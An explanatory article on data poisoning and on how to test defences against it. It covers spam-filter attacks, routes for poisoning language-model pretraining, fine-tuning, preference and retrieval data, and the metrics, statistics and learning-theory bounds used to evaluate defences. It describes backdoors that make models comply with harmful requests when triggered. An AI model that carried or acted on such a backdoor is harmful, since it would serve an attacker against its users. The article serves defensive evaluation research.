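# Testing the defences of machine-learning systems against tampering with training data, features, labels and metadata

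## What can be tampered with, and what the defences are

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, altering or deleting data that a machine-learning system learns from, so that the trained model misbehaves. It works because the system learns its rules from examples, which often come from people its developer has never met, such as customers, website owners, hired annotators and anyone who can post a comment. Researchers have studied the problem for about twenty years. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey weighted towards image recognition, covered more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, and the research has since spread to the large language models behind chatbots.

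Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, that developers adopt many defences against attacks on machine learning because they appear to work in practice, without any guarantee. Testing is therefore the main way to find out whether a given defence holds, and a test is meaningful only if it is clear what the adversary can change and is trying to achieve.

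### A spam filter that learns from reported mail

Suppose a firm runs one spam filter for all its staff. Staff report junk mail, everything they leave alone counts as good mail, and once a week the filter retrains on the lot. SpamBayes, a free filter that became the standard laboratory animal of early poisoning research, learns in roughly this way. For every word $w$ it computes a spam score:

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{s_w}{s_w+h_w}$$

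Here $s_w$ is the share of the spam in the training set that contains the word, and $h_w$ is the same share for good mail (ham). A word's score is near 0 if it occurs almost only in good mail and near 1 if it occurs almost only in spam. SpamBayes then moves the scores of rare words towards a default value and combines the scores of the most informative words in a new message (at most 150) into an overall score. The filter marks the message as good if this score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" otherwise.

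For example, a training set might contain 1,000 spam and 1,000 good messages, with the word "invoice" in 5 of the spam messages and 100 of the good ones. The word's score is 0.05, so it is strong evidence that a message is good. If an adversary can tamper with 50 of the 2,000 messages, the tampering budget is 50 messages. Each message the adversary adds or changes is a tampered record.

The adversary might flip labels by reporting 50 of the good messages containing "invoice" as spam. This raises the word's score to 0.50, and since SpamBayes ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6, "invoice" no longer counts in a message's favour. The adversary might instead alter the features, which are the properties of a record that the system learns from, in this case the words. Adding "invoice" to 50 spam messages that lacked it raises the score to 0.35 and leaves every label correct. Deleting 50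 of the good invoice messages raises the score only to 0.09, because 50 good examples remain. It takes 95 deletions to reach 0.48.

An attacker can also tamper with metadata, such as a message's sender and date. SpamBayes scores the words in a message's header as well as those in its body, so a sender's address gets a score too. If a supplier's address appears on 20 good messages and no spam, its score is 0. If an attacker then forges it on 50 spam messages, the score rises to 0.71. If the firm trains only on the past month's mail, a false date can put a message into the training set or keep it out. Metadata can also decide the label. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes* (2018) considers an adversary who sends mail from an internet address already known for spam. The messages contain the words of ordinary mail but are labelled "spam" because of where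 they come from.

These figures are for one invented word and would differ for another. Deletion's weak results shouldn't reassure anyone, because few people have tried it. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that almost all poisoning work on language models inserts or substitutes text, and they call deletion understudied.

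The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, misled a program that wrote detection rules for computer worms. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked the spam filter SpamBayes in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. Their adversary had less freedom than the one described above. It could write the body of a message but not choose its header, and the victim always correctly labelled the message as spam. In their "dictionary attack", each message contained about 90,000 common words, so the filter learned to associate those words with spam. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail.

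Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their attack, at 1% of the messages, was very large when counted in words. At 2% of the messages, the tampered records held 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset. A budget stated as a share of records can therefore greatly understate the size of an attack.

### What the adversary is after

The dictionary attack aims to lower a spam filter's overall accuracy. When enough good mail lands in the spam folder, people switch the filter off, and all the spam gets through. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and note that it is usually detectable because ordinary performance figures drop.

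A second aim is to make the filter misclassify a particular message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who tries to keep a rival's bid from being read by sending the victim spam full of the rival's company name, products and staff. They tested this on 20 target messages, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An adversary who guessed only 30% of the words in the target still changed how the filter classified it in 60% of cases. Most other mail arrives as before, so the victim has little reason to suspect an attack. An attacker can also cause the opposite error and get spam accepted as good mail. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, describe a spammer who first sends a harmless message made of the same words as a planned advertisement, in a different order. The two messages are identical to a filter that counts single words, so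 if the first enters the training set as good mail, the second is more likely to get through.

The third aim is to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Gu and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 with image classifiers, using a small patch in the picture as the trigger. *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* (2023) applies it to email. The experimenters appended a trigger to 10% of the spam in the training set and relabelled those messages as "good". If the filter learns the association, a spammer can reach the inbox by including the trigger. Ordinary test mail doesn't contain the trigger, so the filter's measured accuracy can remain unchanged, and anyone testing a defence has to measure the backdoor separately from accuracy.

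The difficulty of tampering depends a good deal on who sets the labels. A virus scanner's maker, for instance, may accept files from strangers but label them with its own tools. Attacks that work under this restriction are called "clean-label", though definitions of the term differ. Vassilev and colleagues use it to mean that the adversary doesn't control the label, while Fendley and colleagues use it to mean that a human judge would find the label correct. The dictionary attack meets both definitions, but mail with harmless contents from a blacklisted address meets the first and perhaps not the second.

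### Poisoning is not the same as fooling a finished model

A spammer can also disguise a single message, with misspelt words or added harmless-looking text, without touching the training data. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, lists such adversarial inputs and data poisoning as separate types of attack. Barreno and colleagues call the first kind exploratory and the second causative. A disguise doesn't change the filter, so the next message needs its own, whereas poisoning changes the filter for everyone's later mail. Backdoors involve both kinds of attack, because the adversary has to tamper with the training data and then supply an input that carries the trigger.

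The literature has not always distinguished poisoning a filter's training data from deceiving a finished filter. *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016), a review, classifies a 2004 experiment by Wittel and Wu as "Bayesian poisoning". They padded spam with random words, which got messages past the SpamBayes filter but not past CRM114. Nelson and colleagues count the same experiment as deception of a finished filter, which seems right. The difference matters for defence because, according to the review, frequent retraining weakens attacks of this kind, whereas poisoning relies on retraining to get the attacker's data into the model. Vassilev and colleagues make the same point about the documented poisoning incidents, including mass mailings aimed at Gmail's spam filter, in which the systems all kept updating themselves on what strangers sent them.

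Data tampering is also distinct from model poisoning, in which the adversary tampers with the training code or the finished model and passes the result on. Inspecting the dataset will not detect this.

### Where data enters a language model

The spam filter has one way in, the mailbox. A modern language model has at least four, and different people stand at each.

The largest target is the web corpus used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Automatic crawlers collect its text from a huge number of sites. Some datasets circulate only as lists of web addresses, so someone who buys a lapsed domain can change what later users of the list download. An attacker can also post comments on other people's pages, which requires no purchase. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely such a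 comment is to end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comment sections on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they put test comments into saved copies of those pages and ran the copies through the tools that developers use. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three rates gives a likelihood of about 0.13%.

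At that rate, an adversary who wants 250 tampered documents in the corpus must try about 190,000 pages, which automated posting could achieve. The estimate is based on one crawl and one set of filters, and another developer's pipeline could be stricter or looser. The method does distinguish between routes that work and routes that fail, since text planted through online advertisements never reached the plain text.

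The next stage, post-training, is a smaller round of training that shapes how the model behaves. Part of it uses instructions paired with example answers. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations commonly get these from crowdworkers and open-source communities and find them difficult to vet. These collections are far smaller than a web corpus, so the same number of tampered records makes up a much larger share.

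Human preference ratings are also part of post-training. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is then trained to give answers the reward model predicts people will prefer. A rater who lies flips labels, as in the mailbox example. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which poisoned feedback planted a backdoor, a word that makes the model answer any request it should refuse. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the backdoor enters the reward model first and later training embeds it in the language model.

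The last opportunity for tampering comes after training. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they fetch documents from a database or the web at run time and give them to the model along with the user's question. The same survey reports that a very small number of tampered entries in such a database can control the answers. This attack resembles poisoning because the adversary tampers with a stored collection that serves many users, and the operator can check that collection's sources in much the same way, though the attack could also be grouped with the disguised spam message because the model isn't trained on the tampered entries.

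### Four places to put a defence

The first place to defend against tampering is at the source of the data. Provenance control means restricting who can write to the data, and recording where each record came from and whether it has changed since. For web data, a dataset's publisher can issue a hash for every file, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the hash, and a mismatch shows that the file has changed since the publisher computed it. This requires a trustworthy record made before the tampering. If a page was already malicious when the publisher computed its hash, the hash will still match.

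Data-level defences inspect, filter or rewrite the dataset before training. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) explains that most look for records that differ from the rest, and some repair those records by removing the suspected trigger. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes its own filter, groups these defences by what they need to know. Some rely on all the labels being correct, which is a problem if the adversary flips labels. Others assume nothing and tend to discard large amounts of clean data. A third group compares everything with a small set of verified clean examples, but five representative filters of this kind failed once less than 1% of the verified set was tampered with.

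Nelson and colleagues built an early defence that trains the spam filter with and without a given message, and rejects the message if including it causes clearly more mistakes on other mail. In a small trial, it caught every dictionary-attack message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the contractor's attack, and adjusting the cut-off won't fix this. That attack targets a message that hasn't arrived yet, so the harm may not show up in the mail already available.

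Robust training limits the effect of tampered records that get into the training data. One design splits the dataset into separate parts, trains a model on each and combines their predictions by vote, so that a single added record can corrupt only one vote. The defender must control the training process and have some idea of how many tampered records to expect, since enough of them will change the result of the vote. Robust training usually reduces ordinary performance. When Nelson and colleagues had SpamBayes reset its cut-offs from the data, good mail no longer went to the spam folder under the dictionary attack, but almost all real spam was marked "unsure".

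A model audit examines the finished model for signs of tampering, for example by searching for a pattern that reliably pushes every input towards the same answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, note that defences at this stage use access to the model's internals and a small clean dataset. Many audits also need a correct guess about the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues warn that most assume a fixed pattern, whereas newer triggers can change with the input or lie in the meaning of a text. Still, an audit may be the only one of the four defences available to a company that downloads a model somebody else trained, because the company never sees the training data.

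## How a test is designed and scored

The same basic experiment can test any of the four kinds of defence. Acting as the adversary, the tester tampers with a dataset, then applies the defence and checks whether the resulting model still misbehaves. Most of the difficulty is in the comparisons, because a model may behave as the adversary wants even without tampering, and an attack may fail when no defence is in place.

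### The steps in order

The tester begins by writing down what the adversary knows and may change. The adversary might know the training data, the model's design or the defence itself, and might control whole records or only their labels. Without this description, nobody can tell whether an attack failed because the defence was strong or because the adversary was weak. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks on image classifiers by an adversary who knows all the clean data, the model's design and the training method. The adversary is given this knowledge so that the study measures the strongest possible threat, since attacks prepared on a stand-in model work much less well. An adversary who also knows the defence can tailor the attack to it, which is called an adaptive attack and makes the test harder.

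The tester should next state the tampering budget as both a number of records and a share of the dataset, because researchers disagree about which one determines whether an attack works. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 tampered documents planted a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found that the share mattered, not the count, for an attack that gives a model a hidden fondness for some person, country or religion. In that attack, 2,000 tampered records among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

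The tester then tampers with the data and trains a model on it with no defence, to check that the attack works. Otherwise, a defence could get credit for stopping an attack that would have failed anyway. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 language models with backdoors. Their strongest attacks to turn a model's tone negative succeeded 71% to 85% of the time in four base models but only 5% and 8% of the time in two others, where almost any defence would look excellent.

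The tester then applies the defence, with its settings fixed in advance. A filter removes tampered records, but it also makes the dataset smaller, which alone could weaken an attack. Draganov and colleagues therefore included a dummy defence that removes a random 10% of the records. If a real filter lowers the attack's success no further than the dummy does, its ability to recognise tampering did not help.

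After that, the tester trains a model on whatever the defence has left. Robust training merges these two steps, because the defence is part of the training. In a model audit, the training comes first, and the auditor needs to examine untampered models as well as tampered ones. Otherwise, an audit that flags every model as tampered with would get a perfect score.

The clean control is a model trained in the same way on the same data, but without the tampering. It shows how often the adversary's intended behaviour occurs without an attack. The control's data should match the tampered data in every other respect. In the experiment by Draganov and colleagues, a language model wrote the tampered records under two instructions, to be brief and to love the target. For the control, the same model wrote answers under the first instruction only. With ordinary human-written answers, they couldn't have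 separated the effect of the hidden fondness from the effect of short, machine-written text. *Poisoning the Genome* (2026), which tests attacks on models of DNA, also controls for chance. Its clean and tampered runs share a random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, such as the model's starting values and the order of the data. The runs therefore differ only in the tampered sequences.

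The comparison at the end involves four models:

| | No defence | Defence applied |
|---|---|---|
| **Tampered data** | Does the attack work? | Does it still work? |
| **Clean data** | The clean control | What does the defence cost when nobody attacks? |

The bottom right cell, which covers how a defence behaves when there is no attack, is easy to forget, but most users will be in that position most of the time. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and concluded that researchers report too little about this case.

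### What to count

For a backdoor, the main measure is the attack success rate (ASR) on inputs that contain the trigger:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{trigger}}=\frac{\text{triggered inputs that produce the adversary's behaviour}}{\text{all triggered inputs}}$$

The tester computes $\text{ASR}_{\text{no trigger}}$ in the same way on the same inputs, but without the trigger. The difference between the two rates is the trigger's effect, which can be much smaller than the success rate with the trigger. Hughes and colleagues planted a backdoor in Google's Gemma-3-12B that was meant to make it comply with harmful requests. The model complied with 79% of them when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent.

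When measuring an attack's success rate against a classifier, the tester should leave out inputs whose correct class is already the one the adversary wants, as *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) does. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a flawless and untampered model would show a success rate of 10%.

Some attacks have no trigger and aim at one particular input, as when the contractor wanted a rival's bid to land in the spam folder. Each trained model then gives one success or failure, so the success rate is the share of training runs in which the attack succeeds. Repeated training takes a lot of computation, which tempts people to use few targets. An average over targets can also mislead. Xu and colleagues ran 900 such attacks on pictures of planes, with eight training runs each, and the average success rate was 78.94%. But 58.67% of the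 attacks succeeded every time, while 17.44% succeeded in fewer than 40% of the runs. A defence could lower the average a good deal by protecting the pictures that were already hard to attack, while leaving the easy ones exposed.

Accuracy on clean inputs is the share of ordinary test cases that the model answers correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy}=\frac{\text{ordinary inputs answered correctly}}{\text{all ordinary inputs}}$$

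Free-form text often has no single correct answer, and Fendley and colleagues found few standard measures across tasks. One substitute is perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The meaning of "clean accuracy" also varies. In an experiment with a backdoor that switches the model's language to German, Souly and colleagues use the term for the share of untriggered outputs that stay in English. In the notation above, this is $1-\text{ASR}_{\text{no trigger}}$, and it doesn't measure the quality of the English.

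The same experiment includes a measure of how precise the backdoor is. The testers add a phrase that resembles the trigger but differs from it:

$$\text{near-trigger accuracy}=\frac{\text{near-trigger inputs that produce normal behaviour}}{\text{all near-trigger inputs}}$$

A low value means the model reacts to more than the trigger. Without such a check, a tester can mistake a generally fragile model for one with a working backdoor. In one of the models that Hughes and colleagues trained to label messages as safe or unsafe, 97% of randomly chosen strings flipped the label, so the planted trigger, which also flipped it, hardly differed from any other string.

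The cost to ordinary performance compares the two models in the bottom row of the table:

$$\text{cost}=\text{clean accuracy}_{\text{no defence}}-\text{clean accuracy}_{\text{with defence}}$$

It's important to use clean data when measuring how much accuracy a filter loses by discarding good records. If the tampering lowers accuracy, a filter that removes it will restore some, and this gain can hide the loss. Defences also take time and memory to run, though Abad and colleagues found that papers almost never report either.

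For a filter, three more measures describe what it removes:

$$\text{true positive rate}=\frac{\text{tampered records removed}}{\text{all tampered records}}$$

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{clean records removed}}{\text{all clean records}}$$

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{tampered records removed}}{\text{all records removed}}$$

### A filter at work on 100,000 records

Suppose a dataset has 100,000 records, of which an adversary has tampered with 250. A filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would, on average, sort them like this:

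| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tampered** | 237.5 | 12.5 | 250 |
| **Clean** | 4,987.5 | 94,762.5 | 99,750 |

The filter removes about 237 tampered records and about 4,990 clean ones. Its precision is $237.5/5{,}225$, or 4.5%, so someone who checked the removed records by hand would read about 22 of them for each tampered one. Precision is this low because clean records outnumber tampered ones by 399 to 1, so even a small percentage of the clean records is a lot of records. Overlooking this is known as base-rate neglect, one of the ten pitfalls described in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), which notes that these pitfalls occur even in papers at leading conferences.

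*SAGE* reports a different measure with a similar name, the "false-positive rate among removed examples", which is the share of removed records that were clean. For the filter in this example, that share would be above 95%, while the false positive rate as defined above is 5%.

The low precision may not matter much. Losing 5% of the clean data is often acceptable, provided that the loss doesn't fall mainly on one kind of record. The 12 or so tampered records that remain may matter more, because the model will be trained on them.

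Whether 12 are enough depends on the attack. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, even 100 tampered documents failed, so 12 would presumably have failed too. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained small add-ons for language models to recognise malicious prompts, and found that a handful of tampered examples could be enough. With a base model of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), five tampered examples gave the attack a 58% success rate, and by 15 the rate had levelled off near its maximum. But that training set had only 546 clean examples, so the result may not apply to a dataset of 95,000.

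The adversary can also send more. A filter with a true positive rate of 95% lets one tampered record in 20 through, so an adversary who needs 250 in the final dataset has to plant 5,000. In general the filter multiplies the adversary's effort by

$$\frac{1}{1-\text{true positive rate}}$$

which is 20 at a rate of 95% and 100 at a rate of 99%. An improvement of four percentage points therefore makes the attack five times as laborious. This assumes that every tampered record has the same chance of getting through. An adversary who can work out which kind gets through will send only that kind, and the multiplier then shrinks towards one.

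### What chance can hide

Imagine a defence that blocks every attempt in 300 trials. The natural reading is that the attack no longer works, but an attack that succeeds 1% of the time would also produce no successes in 300 trials about once in 20 tests. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the exact upper limit for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. If there are no events in $n$ independent trials, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ the true rate is at most

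$$1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

With $n=300$ and $\alpha=0.05$ this comes to 0.99%. An approximation at 95% confidence is $3/n$, the "rule of three". *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same reasoning to tests of AI systems. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success, and ruling out 0.1% takes almost 3,000, more than any of the eight test suites the paper reviews contains. A "0%" reported without the number of trials is therefore almost meaningless. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that if a report also doesn't explain its rounding, a reader can't even be sure that there were no successes.

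Rates above zero are uncertain too. With $n$ test cases and a true rate $p$, about 95% of measured rates will fall within

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Draganov and colleagues score each model on 50 questions of the form "Name your favourite …". If these are like a random sample of such questions, a model with a true rate of 50% would score between about 36% and 64% on 95% of such tests. Small differences between defences on a test of this size are therefore weak evidence that one is better, unless they recur across many runs.

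A low rate per attempt may also be little comfort if the adversary can try again. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 27% chance of working at least once in 32 attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found researchers comparing success rates based on very different numbers of attempts. One team reported that its method for getting a chatbot to answer harmful requests succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for an older method. The new method had generated 392 answers per request and picked the most promising, while the older one had generated only one. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once.

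The formula needs attempts that are really independent. If 1% of requests always succeed and the other 99% never do, trying each of them 32 times still gives 1%. The safer course is to record repeated attempts on each test case and work from those. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, does this by asking how often a random selection of $k$ recorded attempts would include a success. If there are $n$ attempts and $c$ of them succeeded, the estimate is

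$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The same report counts an adaptive attack with several rounds as one trial. Each round builds on the last, so counting the rounds separately would make the sample look larger than it is.

### Common faults in design

All of these calculations concern one finished model. Three hundred test inputs can measure precisely how that model behaves, but not how it would have behaved if trained with a different random seed. Lelle first trained one model at each of several budgets (numbers of tampered examples), and the attack's success rate jumped from 1.7% with 10 to 100% with 25. Lelle then trained three models at every budget from 15 to 24 and found that the success rate rose gradually and unevenly. With 22 tampered examples it averaged 69%, lower than with 21, and the standard deviation across seeds was 22 percentage points. Lelle tested every model on the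 same 60 inputs, and the models answered without randomness, so testing each one more wouldn't have narrowed that spread. Accuracy on clean inputs barely changed, so it didn't reveal the instability.

Seeds don't always matter this much. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained image classifiers with 5% of the data tampered, and for three of four attacks the success rate varied by less than half a percentage point. This is probably because those attacks had far more tampered data than they needed, while Lelle's had barely enough. A reasonably good defence will often weaken an attack until it barely works, and the results then depend more on the seed, so using several seeds is particularly important when testing defences. A single seed can be badly misleading. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences for openly released models,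 and with one seed RepNoise did better in two settings. Two more seeds gave the opposite order in both settings. Averaged over all three seeds, BECON was better in one setting and about level with RepNoise in the other.

When the adversary's goal is a kind of text, such as harmful advice, testers usually let another program decide whether an attack succeeded. The errors of this automatic judge go straight into the result. If $\alpha$ is now the true success rate, and the judge has a true positive rate $t$ and a false positive rate $f$, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, the expected measured rate is

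$$t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

If an attack succeeded 2% of the time, and the judge correctly labelled 90% of successes but wrongly labelled 5% of failures as successes, the measured success rate would be 6.7%, and nearly three quarters of the reported successes would be mistakes.

Judges can report different attack success rates for the same answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight judges identical sets of answers that two unpoisoned models had produced in response to harmful requests. On the same 520 answers from one model, Llama-3, one judge found a success rate of 1.9% and another found 7.7%, while a human annotator found 5.0%. The first judge's scores made Llama-3 look safer than the other model and the second's made it look less safe, though the human labels showed little difference between the models. Many of the second judge's extra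 "successes" were refusals that mentioned bombs. The success rate also depended on the cut-off. On a scale from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as successes gave 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. The human labels came from a single person, so they aren't definitive either. Wan and colleagues advise testers to check a judge against a small labelled sample and to publish its instructions, version and cut-off.

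A judge's false alarms inflate an attack's success rate more when the attack gets repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and the tester counts an attack as successful when the judge flags any of 32 outputs, 27% of attacks that produce only harmless outputs will count as successes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a case in which the attack with the best raw score relied on many attempts and had the worst score after a correction for the judge's precision.

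Scoring triggered and untriggered outputs with the same judge, as Hughes and colleagues do, helps somewhat. If the judge's error rates are the same for both, the false alarms cancel in the subtraction, and the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by $t-f$. The error rates can differ when the trigger makes the model produce strange text that the judge scores inaccurately.

Another fault is to let the adversary tamper with more data than any real adversary could. Souly and colleagues report that earlier work on pretraining assumed control of a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. Their largest model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length they used. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated for planted web comments, an adversary would have to comment on more than 100 million pages to get that many into a corpus. A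 defence that fails against such an attack might still stop a realistic one. An unrealistically large attack can also make a defence look better than it is, because a filter that looks for groups of similar records may find a huge attack easily and miss a small one. In *Phantom Transfer*, all the records have been tampered with unless otherwise stated. This suits cases where one untrusted supplier provides the whole dataset, but fits less well where the adversary is one contributor among thousands.

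Many defences have a threshold, a score above which they remove a record or reject a model. A tester who chooses the threshold that works best against the attack under test is using information that a real defender wouldn't have. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) lists "biased parameter selection" among the recurring pitfalls of the field. A tuned threshold can also fail on data unlike the data used to tune it. In Lelle's work, one detector perfectly separated tampered from clean add-ons in the set used to calibrate it. With smaller add-ons, the same threshold caught none of the tampered ones, and with larger add-ons it flagged every clean one. The defender can read an add-on's size from a file and recalibrate, but few properties of an unknown attack are so easy to look up. It is fairer to set the threshold on clean data alone, as Draganov and colleagues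 did with one of their filters, which they adjusted to remove 5% of the records in a separate, untampered dataset.

Some tests report only how many tampered records a filter caught, without training a model on the remaining data. Lelle's figures suggest that this isn't enough, because a detection rate that stops a small attack can fail against a larger one. A filter that caught 60% of 25 tampered examples would leave 10, which in that set-up produced almost no successful attacks. If it caught 60% of 50, it would leave 20, and with 20 the attack succeeded 73% of the time on average.

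*SAGE* avoids the problem by scoring every filter on a model retrained on the cleaned data. In one of its tests, an existing filter called EPIC left the attack's success rate at 30%, the same as with no defence, and lowered accuracy from 61.5% to 55.7%. Retraining a large language model takes a lot of compute, but there are substitutes that take less. For some of their experiments, Souly and colleagues started from a public model saved halfway through its training and trained it for a few hundred more steps on tampered data.

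## Proofs about what any defence can achieve

An experiment shows how a defence fares against the attacks that somebody tried. A mathematical proof can cover every defence and every attack at once, but only for a simplified version of learning. The usual one is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. As Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, explains, the learner gets randomly drawn inputs with their correct labels and has to produce a rule for labelling new inputs from the same source. The rule's error is

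$$\text{error}=\Pr_{x\sim D}[h(x)\neq f(x)]$$

where $D$ is the distribution of inputs, $f$ is the correct rule and $h$ is the learned one. This is an average over ordinary inputs, so common inputs count for a lot and rare ones for very little. The learner usually has to succeed for every possible $D$, because developers seldom know the true one.

In this model, the learner is the whole procedure that turns the dataset into the finished rule. A filter followed by ordinary training counts as a learner, as does robust training, so a limit on all learners also applies to these defences.

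### Two models of the adversary

Valiant added an adversary in 1985, in the malicious noise model. Each training example is clean with probability $1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the noise rate. Otherwise, the adversary replaces it with anything, including a mislabelled example. The adversary knows the correct rule, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power, but can't choose which examples to control. This is roughly the position of a spammer who can send mail to a training mailbox but can't alter anyone else's messages.

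Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, gave the adversary more power. Their adversary sees the whole clean dataset and replaces records of its choice with its own. The number of replacements varies at random around a share $\eta$ of the dataset. Each replacement deletes a clean record, although the total number of records stays the same. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, points out that erasing clean examples can change the mix of those that remain. A nasty adversary is more like an intruder with write access to the whole dataset. In a restricted version of the model, the adversary can change only the labels.

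### Two worlds that look the same

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* (1993) that malicious noise sets a lower limit on a learner's error, however much data and computing time the learner has. The spam filter can illustrate their argument.

Suppose two rules agree about all mail except one supplier's invoices, which make up a share $\varepsilon$ of all messages. In world A the invoices are spam, and in world B they are good mail. Whenever the adversary controls a training example, it submits one of these invoices with the wrong label. The learner then receives the following mixture:

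| Training example | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice labelled "spam" | $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ | $\eta$ |
| Invoice labelled "good" | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ |
| Any other message, correctly labelled | $(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$ | $(1-\eta)(1-\varepsilon)$ |

The two columns are identical if $(1-\eta)\varepsilon=\eta$, which means

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

With 3% corruption, this is $0.03/0.97$, or about 3.1%. In a dataset of 10,000 messages, about 300 are tampered and 9,700 are clean, and 3.1% of the clean ones is also about 300. In both worlds, the dataset therefore contains about 300 invoices labelled "spam" and 300 labelled "good". Ten million messages would contain 300,000 of each, which is no more informative. Whichever label the learner chooses, it will misclassify all the supplier's invoices in one of the two worlds, giving an error of 3.1% there.

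If the invoices are rarer than this, the adversary can produce the same confusion with part of its budget. The proof assumes only that some of the learner's possible rules disagree in the right way. Kearns and Li's own version is slightly more elaborate, because it draws the two classes from separate distributions and requires a low error on both, but the arithmetic is the same.

Solving the equation above for $\eta$ gives the limit as a noise rate, $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is how the literature often states it. A learner that must get its error below $\varepsilon$ can't tolerate this much noise. For an error of 10%, the limit is about 9.1%.

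Some papers give $2\varepsilon/(1+2\varepsilon)$ instead, which is nearly twice as high for small errors. This form applies to randomised rules, which may toss a coin before answering. A rule that calls the disputed invoices spam half the time is wrong about half of them in either world, so its error is only

$$\varepsilon=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

or about 1.5% at 3% corruption. Solving this for $\eta$ gives the second form. The adversary is the same in both cases, and the only difference is whether the rule must always give the same answer to the same input. Kearns and Li remarked that their results also held for randomised rules. For this limit that turned out to be wrong, as Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, showed in 1999 with randomised rules that beat it.

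Accidental errors are much less harmful. If labels flip at random at any rate below 50%, the correct label still has a majority everywhere, so a learner with enough data can still learn many kinds of rule. A test with randomly flipped labels is therefore weak evidence of how a defence would perform against an adversary who concentrates the same number of flips on one kind of message.

### What the nasty adversary gains

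A nasty adversary can turn a correct record into a contradictory one, which both removes evidence for the truth and adds evidence against it. By changing a share $\eta$ of the mail, it can therefore make the correct label uncertain for a share $2\eta$. At 3%, the adversary could relabel 300 of 600 disputed invoices among 10,000 messages, and a fixed rule would then have an error of 6% in one of the worlds. Bshouty and colleagues proved that no fixed rule can guarantee an error below $2\eta$. They also showed that a learner can get arbitrarily close to $2\eta$ if its set of possible rules has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination.

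A coin toss would reduce the error in this example to 3%, but for over twenty years nobody knew whether randomised rules could always achieve $\eta$. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that they cannot, and that the best achievable error is $1.5\eta$, or 4.5% in the example.

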